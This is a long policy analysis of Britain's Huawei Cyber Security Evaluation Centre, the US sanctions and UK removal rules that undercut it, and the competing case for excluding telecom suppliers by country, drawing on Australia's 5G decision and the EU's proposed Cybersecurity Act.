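The NCSC had already started working with Huawei on a way to get HCSEC off the Entity List. On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a separate company that existed only to hold HCSEC and that the United States had not listed. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this "the only option to sustain HCSEC's operation". The controls that kept the centre independent stayed the same, and Ernst & Young went on auditing them. Huawei's Chinese parent company was still the indirect owner.

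The filing history for *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* (company number 12396621) at Companies House, Britain's public register of companies, begins on 10 January 2020. That was four months before the rule that made the transfer urgent, when the auditors were dealing only with the 2019 listing. The register does not include a reason for setting up the company then, but it looks as though somebody had already seen that HCSEC's place inside a listed company was a weakness.

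The rescue solved the access problem, and the auditors kept working. It could not help with the redesigned products. The Board also expected operators to submit far fewer new products because the government had told them to stop buying.

There were also signs that the arrangement with Huawei was becoming less stable. HCSEC's managing director ran the centre under a letter of authority from Huawei that delegated power over money, staff and purchasing. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. Six of the nine hardware deliveries HCSEC requested that year arrived late, though the Board thought no work had suffered. More seriously, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC analysed. The Board blamed uncertainty about a new telecommunications security bill, and said four times in one report that this freedom was vital.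 The report records a promise from Huawei to keep the existing model going for 2021, but none for later years.

Huawei may have had ordinary reasons for each of these, and it did eventually issue the letter. But it had agreed to inspection to sell equipment, and it could no longer sell 5G equipment in Britain. A supplier in that position has much less reason to pay for a good audit.

### The ban becomes law

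Until 2022, operators were following advice on Huawei. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave the government new powers to keep the public networks safe, according to the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022). The government used these powers in October 2022. Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* records that 35 network providers received directions, each with 12 requirements on their use of Huawei's goods and services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, collects the information that shows whether providers comply.

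The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* differs in several ways from the version ministers prepared in 2020, the *Draft Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003*.

| Requirement | Draft, 2020 | Final direction, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop installing Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except for maintenance | After 30 September 2021 | From 14 October 2022 |
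| Keep Huawei to 35% of 5G access networks | From 28 January 2023 | From 31 July 2023 |
| Keep Huawei to 35% of fibre access networks | From 28 January 2023 | From 31 October 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from the network core | By 28 January 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
| Fibre equipment that Huawei changed because of the American rule | Exempt from the ban | No new installation, but installed equipment may stay |
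| Remove Huawei from 5G networks | By 31 December 2027 | By 31 December 2027 |

The government moved back the interim deadlines, partly because the pandemic had slowed the operators' work, but kept the final removal date. It tightened the rule on fibre after consulting fixed-network providers in April 2021 about other suppliers. As a result, the category of redesigned equipment that the NCSC had wanted HCSEC to concentrate on was closed to new products.

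The direction gave the audit more legal force than before over equipment that could stay. Until then, operators could go ahead despite HCSEC's findings, but from April 2023 they could not use Huawei equipment, or install an update to it, unless someone had first evaluated the security risk under the official strategy. Operators also had to be satisfied that the equipment was at least comparable in quality and security to other suppliers' products. Emergency patches were the exception, but ministers had to agree to their continued use.

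It is hard to see how an operator could make that comparison properly, because HCSEC examined only Huawei. The draft had also required that HCSEC receive whatever information the NCSC specified about the tools Huawei used in production. The final requirements omit this provision, which directly addressed the worry about unknown tools.

The government expected HCSEC to evaluate the equipment and thought nothing else offered comparable protection. If HCSEC could no longer do this effectively, ministers would name another arrangement, which they expected would make the operators responsible for the evaluations. Operators may find that difficult. The UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* lists equipment testing before contracts among the areas where Ofcom found providers struggling, though not badly enough for it to open investigations.

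### The reports stop

In September 2020 an MP asked whether the government would report to Parliament quarterly on the removal of Huawei. According to Parallel Parliament's *Telecommunications* (2020), the minister Matt Warman answered that the coming law would ensure "appropriate reporting, compliance and enforcement arrangements". The public has since learned less about Huawei's equipment than it did before.

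The HCSEC Oversight Board published its last report in 2021, on the centre's work in 2020. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a claim in the Telegraph that Nadine Dorries, then the minister in charge, had decided to shelve the next one. HCSEC was still operating in Banbury, but City AM could not establish whether anyone was still writing reports. The Conservative politician Iain Duncan Smith asked why they had stopped appearing. The ministry did not respond in time and Huawei declined to comment.

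The government has now closed the Board. In June 2024 TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported the ministry's explanation that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. The Board had published criticisms that even Huawei's executives had agreed to. The ministry's internal arrangements give outsiders nothing similar to judge, though officials may well supervise HCSEC as closely as before.

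HCSEC's company was still active and meeting its legal duties five years after the rescue. CorpSignals' 2026 copy of its record, *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, includes full accounts for 2024 and a routine confirmation statement from December 2025. The accounts do not show how many products its analysts examined or what they found.

HCSEC has probably survived in the first of the three senses, in that it is still operating. Only officials and operators can now judge whether its results are credible, because nobody else sees them. It can still be decisive about an individual product or update in the networks where Huawei remains, but the government has already decided to remove Huawei from 5G. By December 2026 operators had about a year left to finish the removal. The direction sets no final date for Huawei's fibre equipment, so Britain will still need someone to inspect it after 2027.

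Future restrictions may be less visible. In August, the government published amendments to a cyber security bill (Martin 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). They adapt the Huawei powers for energy, water, transport, health and data centres, among other sectors. Ministers could restrict a supplier without naming it in public or sending it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company receiving the order from discussing it. Huawei, by contrast, knew what Britain suspected and could offer an inspection in response.

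### Could American law have spared the auditors?

The Commerce Department could write exemptions when it wanted to. The Temporary General License let companies maintain existing Huawei networks, because stopping suddenly would have hurt operators and their customers, including some in rural America. It also let people report security flaws in Huawei's products to the company. The department renewed the licence for a few months at a time and let it expire in August 2020, but kept a narrow permanent exemption for security research on networks already in operation.

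Neither measure helped HCSEC with its main difficulty. Its analysts could not get the designs and binaries they needed to look for flaws, so permission to report flaws to Huawei was of little use. Huawei and the British operators also believed that they did not need the temporary licence for maintenance.

The exemption for standards bodies is a closer comparison. Companies from many countries meet in these bodies to agree how telephone equipment should work together, and Huawei was an important participant. After the 2019 listing, American companies were unsure what they could discuss in front of it, and some held back, which left Huawei with more influence over the standards. In June 2020, a month after the new chip rule, the Commerce Department let companies share certain technology with Huawei without a licence when developing standards. In 2022 it widened the exemption to other listed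 organisations and to some software.

The department could have done something similar for inspection, with an exemption allowing Huawei to send designs, binaries and sample equipment to an evaluation centre under the direction of an allied government, solely for security analysis. The United States would have given up very little, because Huawei already had the designs and the transfer would only have moved them to another part of the company, where British officials could look at them.

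However, the United States had an interest in the standards exemption because its own companies were losing influence. It had no such interest in HCSEC, since it was urging its allies to exclude Huawei and a successful inspection made it easier for them to keep Huawei.

Such an exemption would also have achieved little more than the new company did. It would have got the files to Banbury, but Huawei would still have had to redesign the products. To keep the old designs in production, the United States would have had to license the chips themselves, perhaps only for equipment going to a country with an inspection centre. That would have defeated much of the purpose of the sanctions, because it would have left Huawei able to sell 5G equipment to British operators, which the United States was trying to prevent.

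The transfer to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited rescued HCSEC because the Entity List applied only to the organisations it named, and that company was not one of them. The company may soon need an exemption of its own. If Huawei still owns at least half of it, the American rule on affiliates, now on hold until January, would presumably put the auditors back roughly where they were in the summer of 2020. CorpSignals lists no owner and infers that no shareholder has as much as a quarter of the shares. That conflicts with the HCSEC Oversight Board's description of Huawei as the indirect parent, but British registers of controlling owners often leave out foreign parent companies, so the missing entry is weak evidence against Huawei's ownership.

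### Were the sanctions the real reason?

Some people think, with decent evidence, that the American rule gave the British government an excuse to do what it was already under political pressure to do. In March 2020, two months before the rule, 38 Conservative MPs voted against their own government to try to ban Huawei from 5G by the end of 2022, and the government won by only 24 votes. Relations with Beijing worsened that summer, when it imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. On the day of Dowden's announcement, President Trump took personal credit for persuading many countries not to use Huawei.

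The text of the final direction also gives this view some support. One requirement bans equipment that Huawei changed because of the American rule. Another bans any Huawei equipment that operators bought for 5G networks after 2020, even if the sanctions had not affected it and HCSEC could have examined it in the usual way. The stated reason is to remove Huawei from 5G altogether. The government's list of reasons begins with cyber-attacks by the Chinese state and Beijing's power over Chinese companies, and puts the sanctions after Huawei's poor engineering. DCMS's *Final Huawei Designation Notice* (2022), from the ministry then responsible for telecommunications, relies on the cumulative risk. China's intelligence law and Huawei's bad code were both well known in January 2020, when the government decided Huawei could stay.

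The same fact can also support the view that the July decision had a technical basis. If those dangers were tolerable in January and intolerable in July, something else must have changed, and the biggest change in the technical case was the American rule. The government had held out against strong American pressure in January. In July the NCSC distinguished old equipment from redesigned equipment, and fibre from 5G, and it recommended against removing everything. An agency looking for an excuse would have had little reason to make those distinctions.

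The government gave a practical reason for the 2027 deadline. Operators could maintain their 5G networks only with equipment and spares from before the sanctions, and ministers thought too few good-quality stocks would remain after that date. This is plausible, but ministers also wrote that stocks "may be exhausted" and that they wanted a fixed date to give the market certainty. If shortage had been the only problem, operators could have removed the equipment as their spares ran out.

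The sanctions seem a good explanation for Britain's refusal to accept new, redesigned equipment, since the NCSC would probably have advised against accepting it under any government. Politics explains more of the decision to remove equipment that already worked and that HCSEC had been examining for years. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the sanctions were themselves a form of American pressure. The NCSC's prediction that Washington would keep tightening them until they worked was a political judgement that mattered a great deal to the engineering.

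## The case for choosing suppliers by country

Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in August 2018, nine months before the United States put the company on the Entity List and before any sanctions had interfered with inspections. Australian officials had decided that inspection could not make the equipment safe enough even when everyone cooperated. Their reasoning is still the clearest argument for choosing suppliers by country.

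### Australia's decision

The Australian Government's announcement, *Government provides 5G security guidance to Australian carriers* (2018), names neither Huawei nor China. Much of it concerns the design of mobile networks. The core of a network handles sensitive functions, such as checking who may connect, routing calls and billing. The edge consists of the radios and other equipment that phones connect to. Operators used to keep the two separate, so they could buy radios from a supplier they did not fully trust and still protect the core. The government expected 5G to move sensitive functions towards the edge until the distinction disappeared.

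The Australian government found "no combination of technical security controls that sufficiently mitigate the risks". Operators had a new legal duty to protect their networks from interference, and the government warned that they might fail to meet it if they used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", meaning orders that bypass the courts. Huawei announced on Twitter that the government had banned the company and ZTE from supplying 5G equipment, and said it would never hand Australian customers' data to Chinese spy agencies, according to AOL's *Australia bans Huawei from 5G network over security concerns* (2018).

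Simeon Gilding was on the team that looked for such controls at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. His article *5G choices* (2020), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, describes that work and criticises Britain for letting Huawei stay. The team drew up pages of measures to stop a capable state from getting into the networks through a vendor, but failed. It then considered what Australia's own spies could do if they could give orders to a 5G supplier, and whether anyone could stop them. The team concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know". If someone did find out, the spies could deny it, and the victims would already have spent billions on the equipment.

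Gilding's account carries weight because people whose job is to break into networks rarely explain themselves this openly. But neither he nor the government published the controls the team had tried, so outsiders cannot judge what level of risk counted as failure. British officials, who share much intelligence with Australia, examined the same company and thought they could manage the risk.

The two countries disagreed partly about engineering. According to testimony at British parliamentary hearings in 2019, the line between core and edge would still hold in Britain because its geography would lead to a different network design. Gilding did not see why geography would matter. Mature 5G gets its speed by doing sensitive work close to the customer, and an operator that avoids this gives up most of the benefits of 5G.

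### What Beijing could order a company to do

The argument from legal compulsion applies even to honest suppliers, because it concerns who can give them orders. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep its secrets. Gilding wrote that his concerns were not about Huawei or the quality of its products, and that nobody could reasonably expect the company to refuse the Communist Party.

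If this is right, HCSEC's finding that bad engineering caused the flaws offers little reassurance, because it concerned what Huawei had already done, and Beijing could give the order later.

An order compelling a 5G vendor to help would be very useful to an intelligence agency. Hackers normally have to find a flaw in a particular piece of equipment, and often have to combine several. Defenders may then undo months of work by fixing one of them. A 5G vendor already has access because it maintains the equipment. Gilding concluded that compelling the vendor eliminates the effort of getting in.

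Huawei has relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law does not let the government force a manufacturer to plant backdoors. That opinion answers only part of the argument, since Gilding was as worried about the Communist Party's political power over Chinese companies as about the law. No audit could settle whether the Chinese authorities could compel a company to cooperate.

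A better objection is that other governments can compel their companies too. American surveillance law allows secret orders to communications companies, though a special court oversees the programme. *5G and National Security*, a paper from the Brussels trade-policy institute ECIPE, compared the distrust of Chinese vendors with the distrust of American online services after the Snowden revelations. It predicted that security screening would shift from assessing vendors to assessing foreign governments and their control over vendors. Under such a test, a buyer has to decide which governments are likely to use their power against it. Gilding made that decision about China, citing its large-scale hacking of foreign networks as evidence of its intentions.

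American policy rests on a similar judgement. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and American officials then urged allies to exclude the companies as well. Few were persuaded at first. The Wilson Quarterly (2020) reports that by February 2020 Huawei had announced ninety 5G contracts, just under half of them with European operators. The May 2020 rule on chip-making tools did more to change British policy than American officials' arguments had.

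### One update away

Even if Huawei is innocent and HCSEC has checked everything in the network, operators will still install new software next month. Gilding thought a code review gave no confidence at all "when you are one update away from being owned" ("owned" is hackers' slang for under an attacker's control).

Audits can sometimes cover software updates. HCSEC eventually matched eight builds a year to their source code, and since April 2023 British operators have had to evaluate an update before they install it. A country could match every update to its source code if it had enough analysts and the supplier made its builds reproducible.

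Audits are weakest in emergencies. Gilding imagined engineers trying to spot an intelligence agency's code while the network was down and customers were screaming. British law makes an exception for urgent patches, because leaving a known hole open may be worse. An attacker who knows of an ordinary flaw could use it to cause an emergency, and the vendor would then send a malicious repair that nobody has time to read.

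### How many units an inspector would have to open

Inspectors can take apart only a few of the units a company sells. Suppose someone has altered one unit in every 1,000. The chance that 100 randomly chosen units are all clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so inspectors who examine 100 units have roughly a 10% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance they need to examine 2,995 units, and for a 99% chance about 4,600.

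If inspectors check 100 random units and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all units are bad. In a network of 20,000 base stations, almost 600 could still be bad.

These figures hold only if inspectors recognise every altered unit they open. If they recognise half, they need to open about 6,000 units for a 95% chance of finding one. The figures also depend on choosing units at random, but HCSEC requested its hardware from Huawei's headquarters. A company that knows which unit is going to the laboratory can send a clean one, and testing more samples won't help. Inspectors can avoid this by taking equipment from operators' masts and warehouses.

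An attacker may also need to tamper with far fewer than one unit in 1,000. If they tamper with only the unit that serves the defence ministry in a network of 10,000, inspectors have to open 9,500 units to have a 95% chance of finding it. The inspectors would destroy many of those units, because examining a chip's circuits means taking the chip apart.

Sampling works better when it is repeated over years and the supplier has a lot to lose. If inspectors open 100 random units every year and the altered share stays at one in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of finding one within ten years. A company that sells in 140 countries might not accept that risk, because it could lose most of its foreign business over one proven implant. But this deters the company more than its government. A state preparing for war may care much less about a telephone company's export sales, and war is what most worries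 people who would exclude suppliers by country.

### Dependence as the danger

Even if an inspection could prove that equipment contained nothing malicious, the buyer would still need its maker for spare parts and repairs. Gilding worried less about espionage than about whether people could still communicate. Encryption can partly protect the content of messages from someone who controls the equipment, but it cannot stop anyone with access to the radio network from switching the radios off, which is already possible in 4G.

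If ministers know that a hostile government could shut down their phone network in a crisis, they may give in to its demands before it tries. An inspection report cannot remove that pressure, because it describes the equipment, and the threat comes from the relationship between the two states.

This is the strongest part of the case, but it also makes choosing suppliers from friendly countries less safe than it sounds. Network equipment stays in service for many years, so a buyer has to guess which countries will be friendly throughout that time. Gilding himself counted American measures against Huawei among the risks of buying from the company. In June 2026 an American order cut British testers off from Anthropic's newest models, although the United States and Britain were not in a dispute.

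Australia has also had to accept some dependence. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *5G security guidance* (2025) keeps the 2018 policy but concedes that some exposure to foreign governments' orders "may be unavoidable" because a few companies dominate the market for certain parts. It tells operators to check where a vendor develops and manufactures its products and whether it is reselling someone else's technology. It states that there is no list of banned vendors or countries, so operators must work out for themselves who might receive such orders. They must apply security controls whichever vendor they choose, and if another company runs part of their network, they must be able to cut off its access themselves.

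### Europe tries to make it law

The European Commission has tried to make choosing suppliers by country compulsory. For years the EU only gave advice, including a 2023 call for member states to exclude Huawei and ZTE from mobile networks. About ten did, according to CursDeGuvernare's *17 CEO ai unor companii de telecomunicații europene avertizează Comisia*. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act (CSA2) that would make removal mandatory, as Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026) explains.

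According to Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*, the draft said that after a risk assessment, the Commission could designate a country that posed "serious and structural" non-technical risks. It could then list suppliers as high-risk because of their ties to that country and identify the parts of networks where their components mattered most, all without having to find a fault in a product.

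Operators would have 36 months after the list was published to remove the listed suppliers' components from those parts. DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) reads the deadline as covering mobile, fixed and satellite networks. The worst violations could bring penalties of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The European Parliament's summary says the framework would cover 18 critical sectors, so it could apply to power grids and railways as well as telephone networks.

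In May, several member states questioned whether the EU had the legal power to impose the supplier rules in its Cybersecurity Act 2, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. An adviser to the EU's highest court had recently written, in a case that the operator Elisa brought in Estonia, that only member states may decide how to protect their national security. In September, member states also proposed replacing the fixed 36-month deadline for removing risky suppliers with one that depends on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, as Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports.

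*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that EU governments dropped the designation of countries altogether in late November 2026. Fear of retaliation was one reason. The Netherlands had asked the other governments to consider that risk, and Beijing had threatened "necessary measures", according to *ΕΕ* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The governments' version, which was not yet law in early December, would still let the EU ban particular companies after assessments of non-technical risks in each sector.

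Banning companies instead of countries changes less than it seems to, since a supplier's home government can still be the reason for the ban. But officials will have to make the case against each company, and they will no longer have to declare a whole country a threat. The retreat from country bans also exposes a problem with them, which is that governments adopt them for protection in a conflict, but formally naming a country as a threat can help bring that conflict about.

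### What removal would cost

The Commission estimated that removing the equipment would cost €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years. *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks*, by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade association, puts the cost at €30 billion to €40 billion. Seven operator groups, including Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Orange, paid for that report. Telepolis.pl's *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty* compares the two estimates.

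| Part of the network | Commission (€ billion) | GSMA Intelligence (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 10–13 | 16–22 |
| Transmission between sites | Not counted | 9–12 |
| Fixed broadband | Not counted | 5 |
| Total | 10–13 | 30–40 |

About two-thirds of the gap comes from parts of the network that the Commission left out. On mobile networks alone, the operators' figure is still some 60% to 70% higher than the Commission's.

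Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long argued for removing Chinese equipment, rejects the larger estimate. It says GSMA Intelligence assumed a sudden replacement, whereas operators replace equipment in stages as they modernise. Suppose a base station costs €30,000 and lasts ten years. An operator that has to replace it after six years pays the €30,000 four years early, so the law costs it roughly four years of use, or €12,000. Counting only the lost years gives a much lower figure than counting the full price, but it assumes that the operator can raise the money early. The number of lost years depends on the deadline, so the governments' flexible version would cost less than the Commission's.

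The consultancy also accuses GSMA Intelligence of using sources close to Chinese companies. It says operators created their own problem by buying from high-risk vendors after 2019, against EU advice. It counts about 70 5G networks in the EU that use only Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. Germany, Italy and Spain account for more than 55% of what remains. The consultancy estimates that replacing Huawei in German base stations would cost about €2.5 billion.

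It cites Britain and Denmark as proof that removal can go smoothly and cost less than operators predict. The British example is weaker than it sounds, because Britain gave operators more than seven years, over twice the 36 months the Commission proposed, and still had to postpone the interim deadlines.

On 15 September 2026, the chief executives of 17 European operators published an open letter through their trade association, Connect Europe, titled *Correcting the course to support European Tech Leadership*. They warned that replacing equipment could cost up to €40 billion, the top of GSMA Intelligence's range, and take money from fibre, 5G and 6G. Key4biz's *Industry TLC, appello di 17 Ceo alla Ue* reports that they also put annual investment at €64 billion. Over three years, replacement would take 16% to 21% of that investment each year on the operators' estimate, and 5% to 7% on the Commission's.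 The higher figure would strain investment but not stop it. The letter also asked for spectrum licences of at least 40 years, and the same executives have been seeking looser merger rules, so security was one item in a longer lobbying effort.

Beijing welcomed the letter. *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited earlier assessments putting the EU's losses from the act at more than €360 billion over five years. That is nine times the operators' highest figure, and China has an obvious interest in a high estimate.

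### Years with distrusted equipment

A ban on buying equipment does not remove what is already installed. Germany agreed to take Huawei out of the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026 but set a 2029 deadline for other parts. Australia's decision covered only 5G, and its 2025 guidance only suggests that 4G operators consider following it. Under the European governments' proposal, some operators might have more than three years to remove equipment.

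Between a ban and the removal of the banned equipment, the supplier still sends updates to the network, even though the government has announced that it does not trust the supplier. With no future sales at stake, the supplier has less reason to help inspectors. Its home government also knows when its access will end, so if it ever means to use that access, it has a reason to do so before then. Inspection matters more in these years than it did before the ban, but a country that relied on exclusion from the start may have no inspectors who know the equipment. Britain had such inspectors because it had spent a decade training them.

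People who favour excluding a supplier can still accept audits, since a government can ban new purchases and inspect the old equipment until it is removed. But the government then has to pay for both the ban and the inspections, and persuade the supplier to keep sending source code after losing new sales.

### Fewer companies to buy from

Huawei and ZTE have about 32% of Europe's telecommunications equipment market, and Ericsson and Nokia have most of the rest. The figures appear in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, a summary of arguments against the act in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. GSMA Intelligence expects the cost of building mobile networks to rise by 24% with fewer competitors, or by 42% if the largest supplier takes all the business.

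BEREC (2026), which represents the EU's telecommunications regulators, raised the same concern, and regulators have less reason to exaggerate than operators. It supports the aim of the phase-out but warns that, without a credible industrial policy, keeping companies out could reduce competition, raise costs and let European technology fall behind. Fewer suppliers can also make networks less secure, because if one company supplies most of a country's base stations, one faulty update can cut off mobile service across most of the country. The risk of relying on too few suppliers is why the NCSC allowed redesigned Huawei equipment in British fibre networks for a while.

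Gilding replied that a government that includes a distrusted supplier for the sake of diversity has to say which part of its network it is willing to expose. Britain's 35% limit looked to him like an admission that its controls might not work. That is a fair reading, but the limit could equally be a sensible precaution against any supplier failing. The two sides disagree about whether a deliberate attack through one vendor is more likely than an accident that brings down a network with too few vendors, and there is little data on either.

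For AI, excluding suppliers by country can increase dependence. European industry associations warned in a joint letter that an EU ban on openly published AI models based on their origin could leave Europe relying on a few proprietary models from outside the EU (InfoCom, *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών*, 2026). Suppliers can switch off those proprietary models, whereas nobody can recall a model once it has been openly published.

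### Flaws in trusted suppliers' products

Choosing suppliers by country does not ensure that the permitted products are secure. EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026) describes how Russia attacked the satellite network of the American company Viasat to disrupt Ukrainian communications and also cut off broadband customers across Europe. Russia needed no legal power over Viasat to do this. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers, whom security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large American telephone companies, even though the United States had largely kept Huawei out of its main networks. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The 5G Trap* had noted years earlier that the United States was not confident it could protect its 5G network from China even if American companies built it.

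These attacks do not refute the argument that a government could compel a vendor to help it. The hackers had to find a way in, whereas a vendor under orders would have given them access. But a government that knows only where its suppliers come from cannot tell how hard their systems are to break into. HCSEC found publicly known flaws from 2006 in Huawei's base stations, and nobody has published a comparable study of Ericsson's or Nokia's. If their code were equally bad, replacing Huawei would improve security less than ministers expected, for the same money.

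The industry associations' letter proposed a narrower rule, under which restrictions based on a supplier's identity would cover only components that the supplier can still reach, update or influence after installation. The rule would apply to a base station that receives software from its maker but not to a steel mast. It fits the arguments about updates and remote control well, but the argument about dependence less well, because a customer can run out of spare parts for equipment that has never been online. It would also require inspectors to establish which components the supplier can reach.

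## The case that inspection can last if it is built to

In February 2019, while British ministers were deciding what to do about Huawei, the NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, explained the agency's approach in a blog post (mentioned in PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor*). He argued that engineers should design a network so that no single supplier can bring it down, by mistake or on purpose. Inspection is then one of several defences, so if a quarrel between governments interrupts it, the network is weaker but still protected by the others.

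Levy's approach requires less of inspectors than the Australian one did. Gilding's team looked for controls that would stop a hostile vendor and concluded that none would. Levy expected some attacks to succeed and wanted to limit the damage.

### Designing for a bad supplier

Ciaran Martin, who ran the NCSC, made the same case in a speech in Brussels that month. According to Tech Monitor (2019), he argued that if the compromise of one supplier could cause a national catastrophe, "you've built it the wrong way".

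The NCSC gave MPs a fuller version in April 2020, in an annex to *The Security of 5G*, by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Ministry of Defence. The NCSC assumed that the Chinese state could fully compel any company based in China, and that any equipment, from any supplier, could fail or be compromised by an attacker. It therefore agreed with Gilding about Beijing's power over Huawei but disagreed about what a network operator could do about it.

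Britain's rules of January 2020 followed this approach, combining a ban on Huawei at sensitive sites with the 35% limit and HCSEC's inspections. A year earlier, Levy had said he was happy to have Huawei in parts of the network "that are kind of dumb" (Clarke, 2019). The NCSC accepted that 5G might spread sensitive functions across several hundred data centres, but it would exclude Huawei from those functions wherever they ran. It called the claim that core and edge could no longer be separated "not just simplistic but wrong". It argued that if the claim were true, an intruder who got in through any supplier's equipment would threaten the whole network, and 5G would be too dangerous to build.

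Martin applied the same reasoning to accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Stresses 5G's Challenges Outweigh China Threat* reports that he said if China could use Huawei's access equipment to do damage that nobody could contain, a Western vendor's mistake could do it too. Large mistakes do happen, as in 2018, when a flaw in Ericsson's software cut off customers of the British operator O2 for hours.

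The comparison with accidents is a good reason to build networks this way, but it understates the danger of an attack, because the vendor hurries to help after an accident, while an attacker can choose the worst day, disable every unit at once and withhold the repair. If 35% of 20,000 base stations fail together, 7,000 masts stop working, and whether people can still make calls depends on how well the other suppliers' masts cover the same places. The British government conceded that technical measures alone could not deal with national dependence on one vendor, so it set the limit. Without one, the NCSC thought Britain could realistically become dependent on Huawei within three years, according to Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020).

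Layers also protect a network less well if the same event can defeat several of them. Suppose inspectors miss 30% of dangerous flaws, and the network's other defences fail to contain 20% of the attacks that exploit them. If the two failures are independent, 6% of the flaws can lead to serious harm. In a conflict the failures may well be connected, because a supplier that stops sending code to the auditors will probably stop sending repairs to the operators too. The most valuable layers are then those that need nothing from the supplier, such as a second vendor's masts nearby. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, gave another example in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) session on 5G, saying that the armed forces could use landlines and their own radios if 5G failed.

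The government also warned that other countries could not easily copy its approach, because it relied on British expertise and long experience with Huawei.

### One test for every supplier

Huawei proposed that every vendor should face the same test. When the company opened a centre in Brussels in March 2019 where customers could examine its products, its deputy chairman argued that trust should rest on facts anyone can verify against common standards. Hu (2019), in *Digital trust is built on standards and verifiable facts*, also called for neutral third parties to certify products and quoted the company's security motto, "Assume nothing. Believe nobody. Check everything." When HCSEC's results for 2019 came out, Huawei again asked for an equal benchmark for all vendors, according to TechRound's *Vulnerability in Huawei equipment, GCHQ discovers*.

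The company had an obvious interest in a common test, which would treat it like its competitors, and it had spent years sending HCSEC incomplete source code. But the NCSC's evidence supports much of the argument. The agency assumed that a dishonest employee at any vendor might plant something malicious, and it had been involved in cases where investigators found that this had happened. It also assumed that hackers might break into any vendor and alter its products, as had happened to the American company Juniper Networks, whose customers were exposed for more than a year before anyone noticed. Levy said in 2019 that security was "fundamentally broken in the telecoms sector", according to Threatpost.

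Martin pointed out that the supplier's country of origin was not among the main causes of concern in the roughly 1,200 significant incidents the NCSC had handled. This is good evidence about ordinary attacks but weaker evidence about war, because a state saving its access for a war would not have appeared in the figures.

A test that applies to every supplier should also hold up better in a diplomatic quarrel. An inspection centre for one Chinese company implies an accusation, and China can retaliate against it or use it as a bargaining chip. If every supplier takes the same test, a government that withdraws its own company only hurts that company's sales, and the laboratory would keep its other customers and its staff.

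Laboratories can test a product's security but not whether its maker will put the customer's interests ahead of its government's. Encompass' *5G* argues that Europe has to judge the two separately. This limit is the usual objection, but it doesn't count against a common test, because Britain could have tested every vendor to one standard and still watched Huawei more closely.

### The supplier pays the auditor

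Inspection is a useful layer only if people have reason to trust it. That depends on who controls the auditors' staff and money, and whether the auditors can choose what to examine and get what they ask for on time. It also depends on how skilled they are, who sees their results, and what happens if the supplier doesn't fix its products. HCSEC's record has evidence on all of these, partly because of the yearly Ernst & Young audits.

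Huawei paid for HCSEC, but the British government paid for the Ernst & Young audit. The auditors who wrote the report had the same high-level clearance as HCSEC's staff. They examined how HCSEC handled its budget, staff, purchasing, choice of work and reporting, and how well the rest of Huawei cooperated. For the 2020 audit, they started in the autumn with the design of the controls, then did a preliminary review, and tested a full year of records in January 2021. They found no major concerns for 2019 and concluded that the controls had also worked in 2020, with four exceptions.

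The HCSEC Oversight Board had agreed that Ernst & Young's yearly audit would not assess whether a supplier should own the centre, how competent the analysts were, or whether the building and computers were secure. The audit also excluded disaster recovery and business continuity. Business continuity would naturally include what happens if Huawei stops paying, so the audit left out the risk that matters most in a conflict.

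Huawei also had some influence over the audit. Under the Board's terms of reference, the chair and the deputy chair, who was a Huawei director, had to agree on the auditor. The audit's scope was to follow a letter from Huawei's headquarters, unless the Board agreed on another standard.

None of this seems to have softened HCSEC's findings. Its analysts, whose careers depended on security clearances sponsored by the NCSC, produced the most damaging public evidence about Huawei's engineering. Cleared staff and an outside audit therefore guard fairly well against a supplier buying favourable results, but they do not stop it from ending the arrangement. Huawei also got some publicity for its money, advertising in 2019 that no other technology supplier in Britain was open to as much independent scrutiny.

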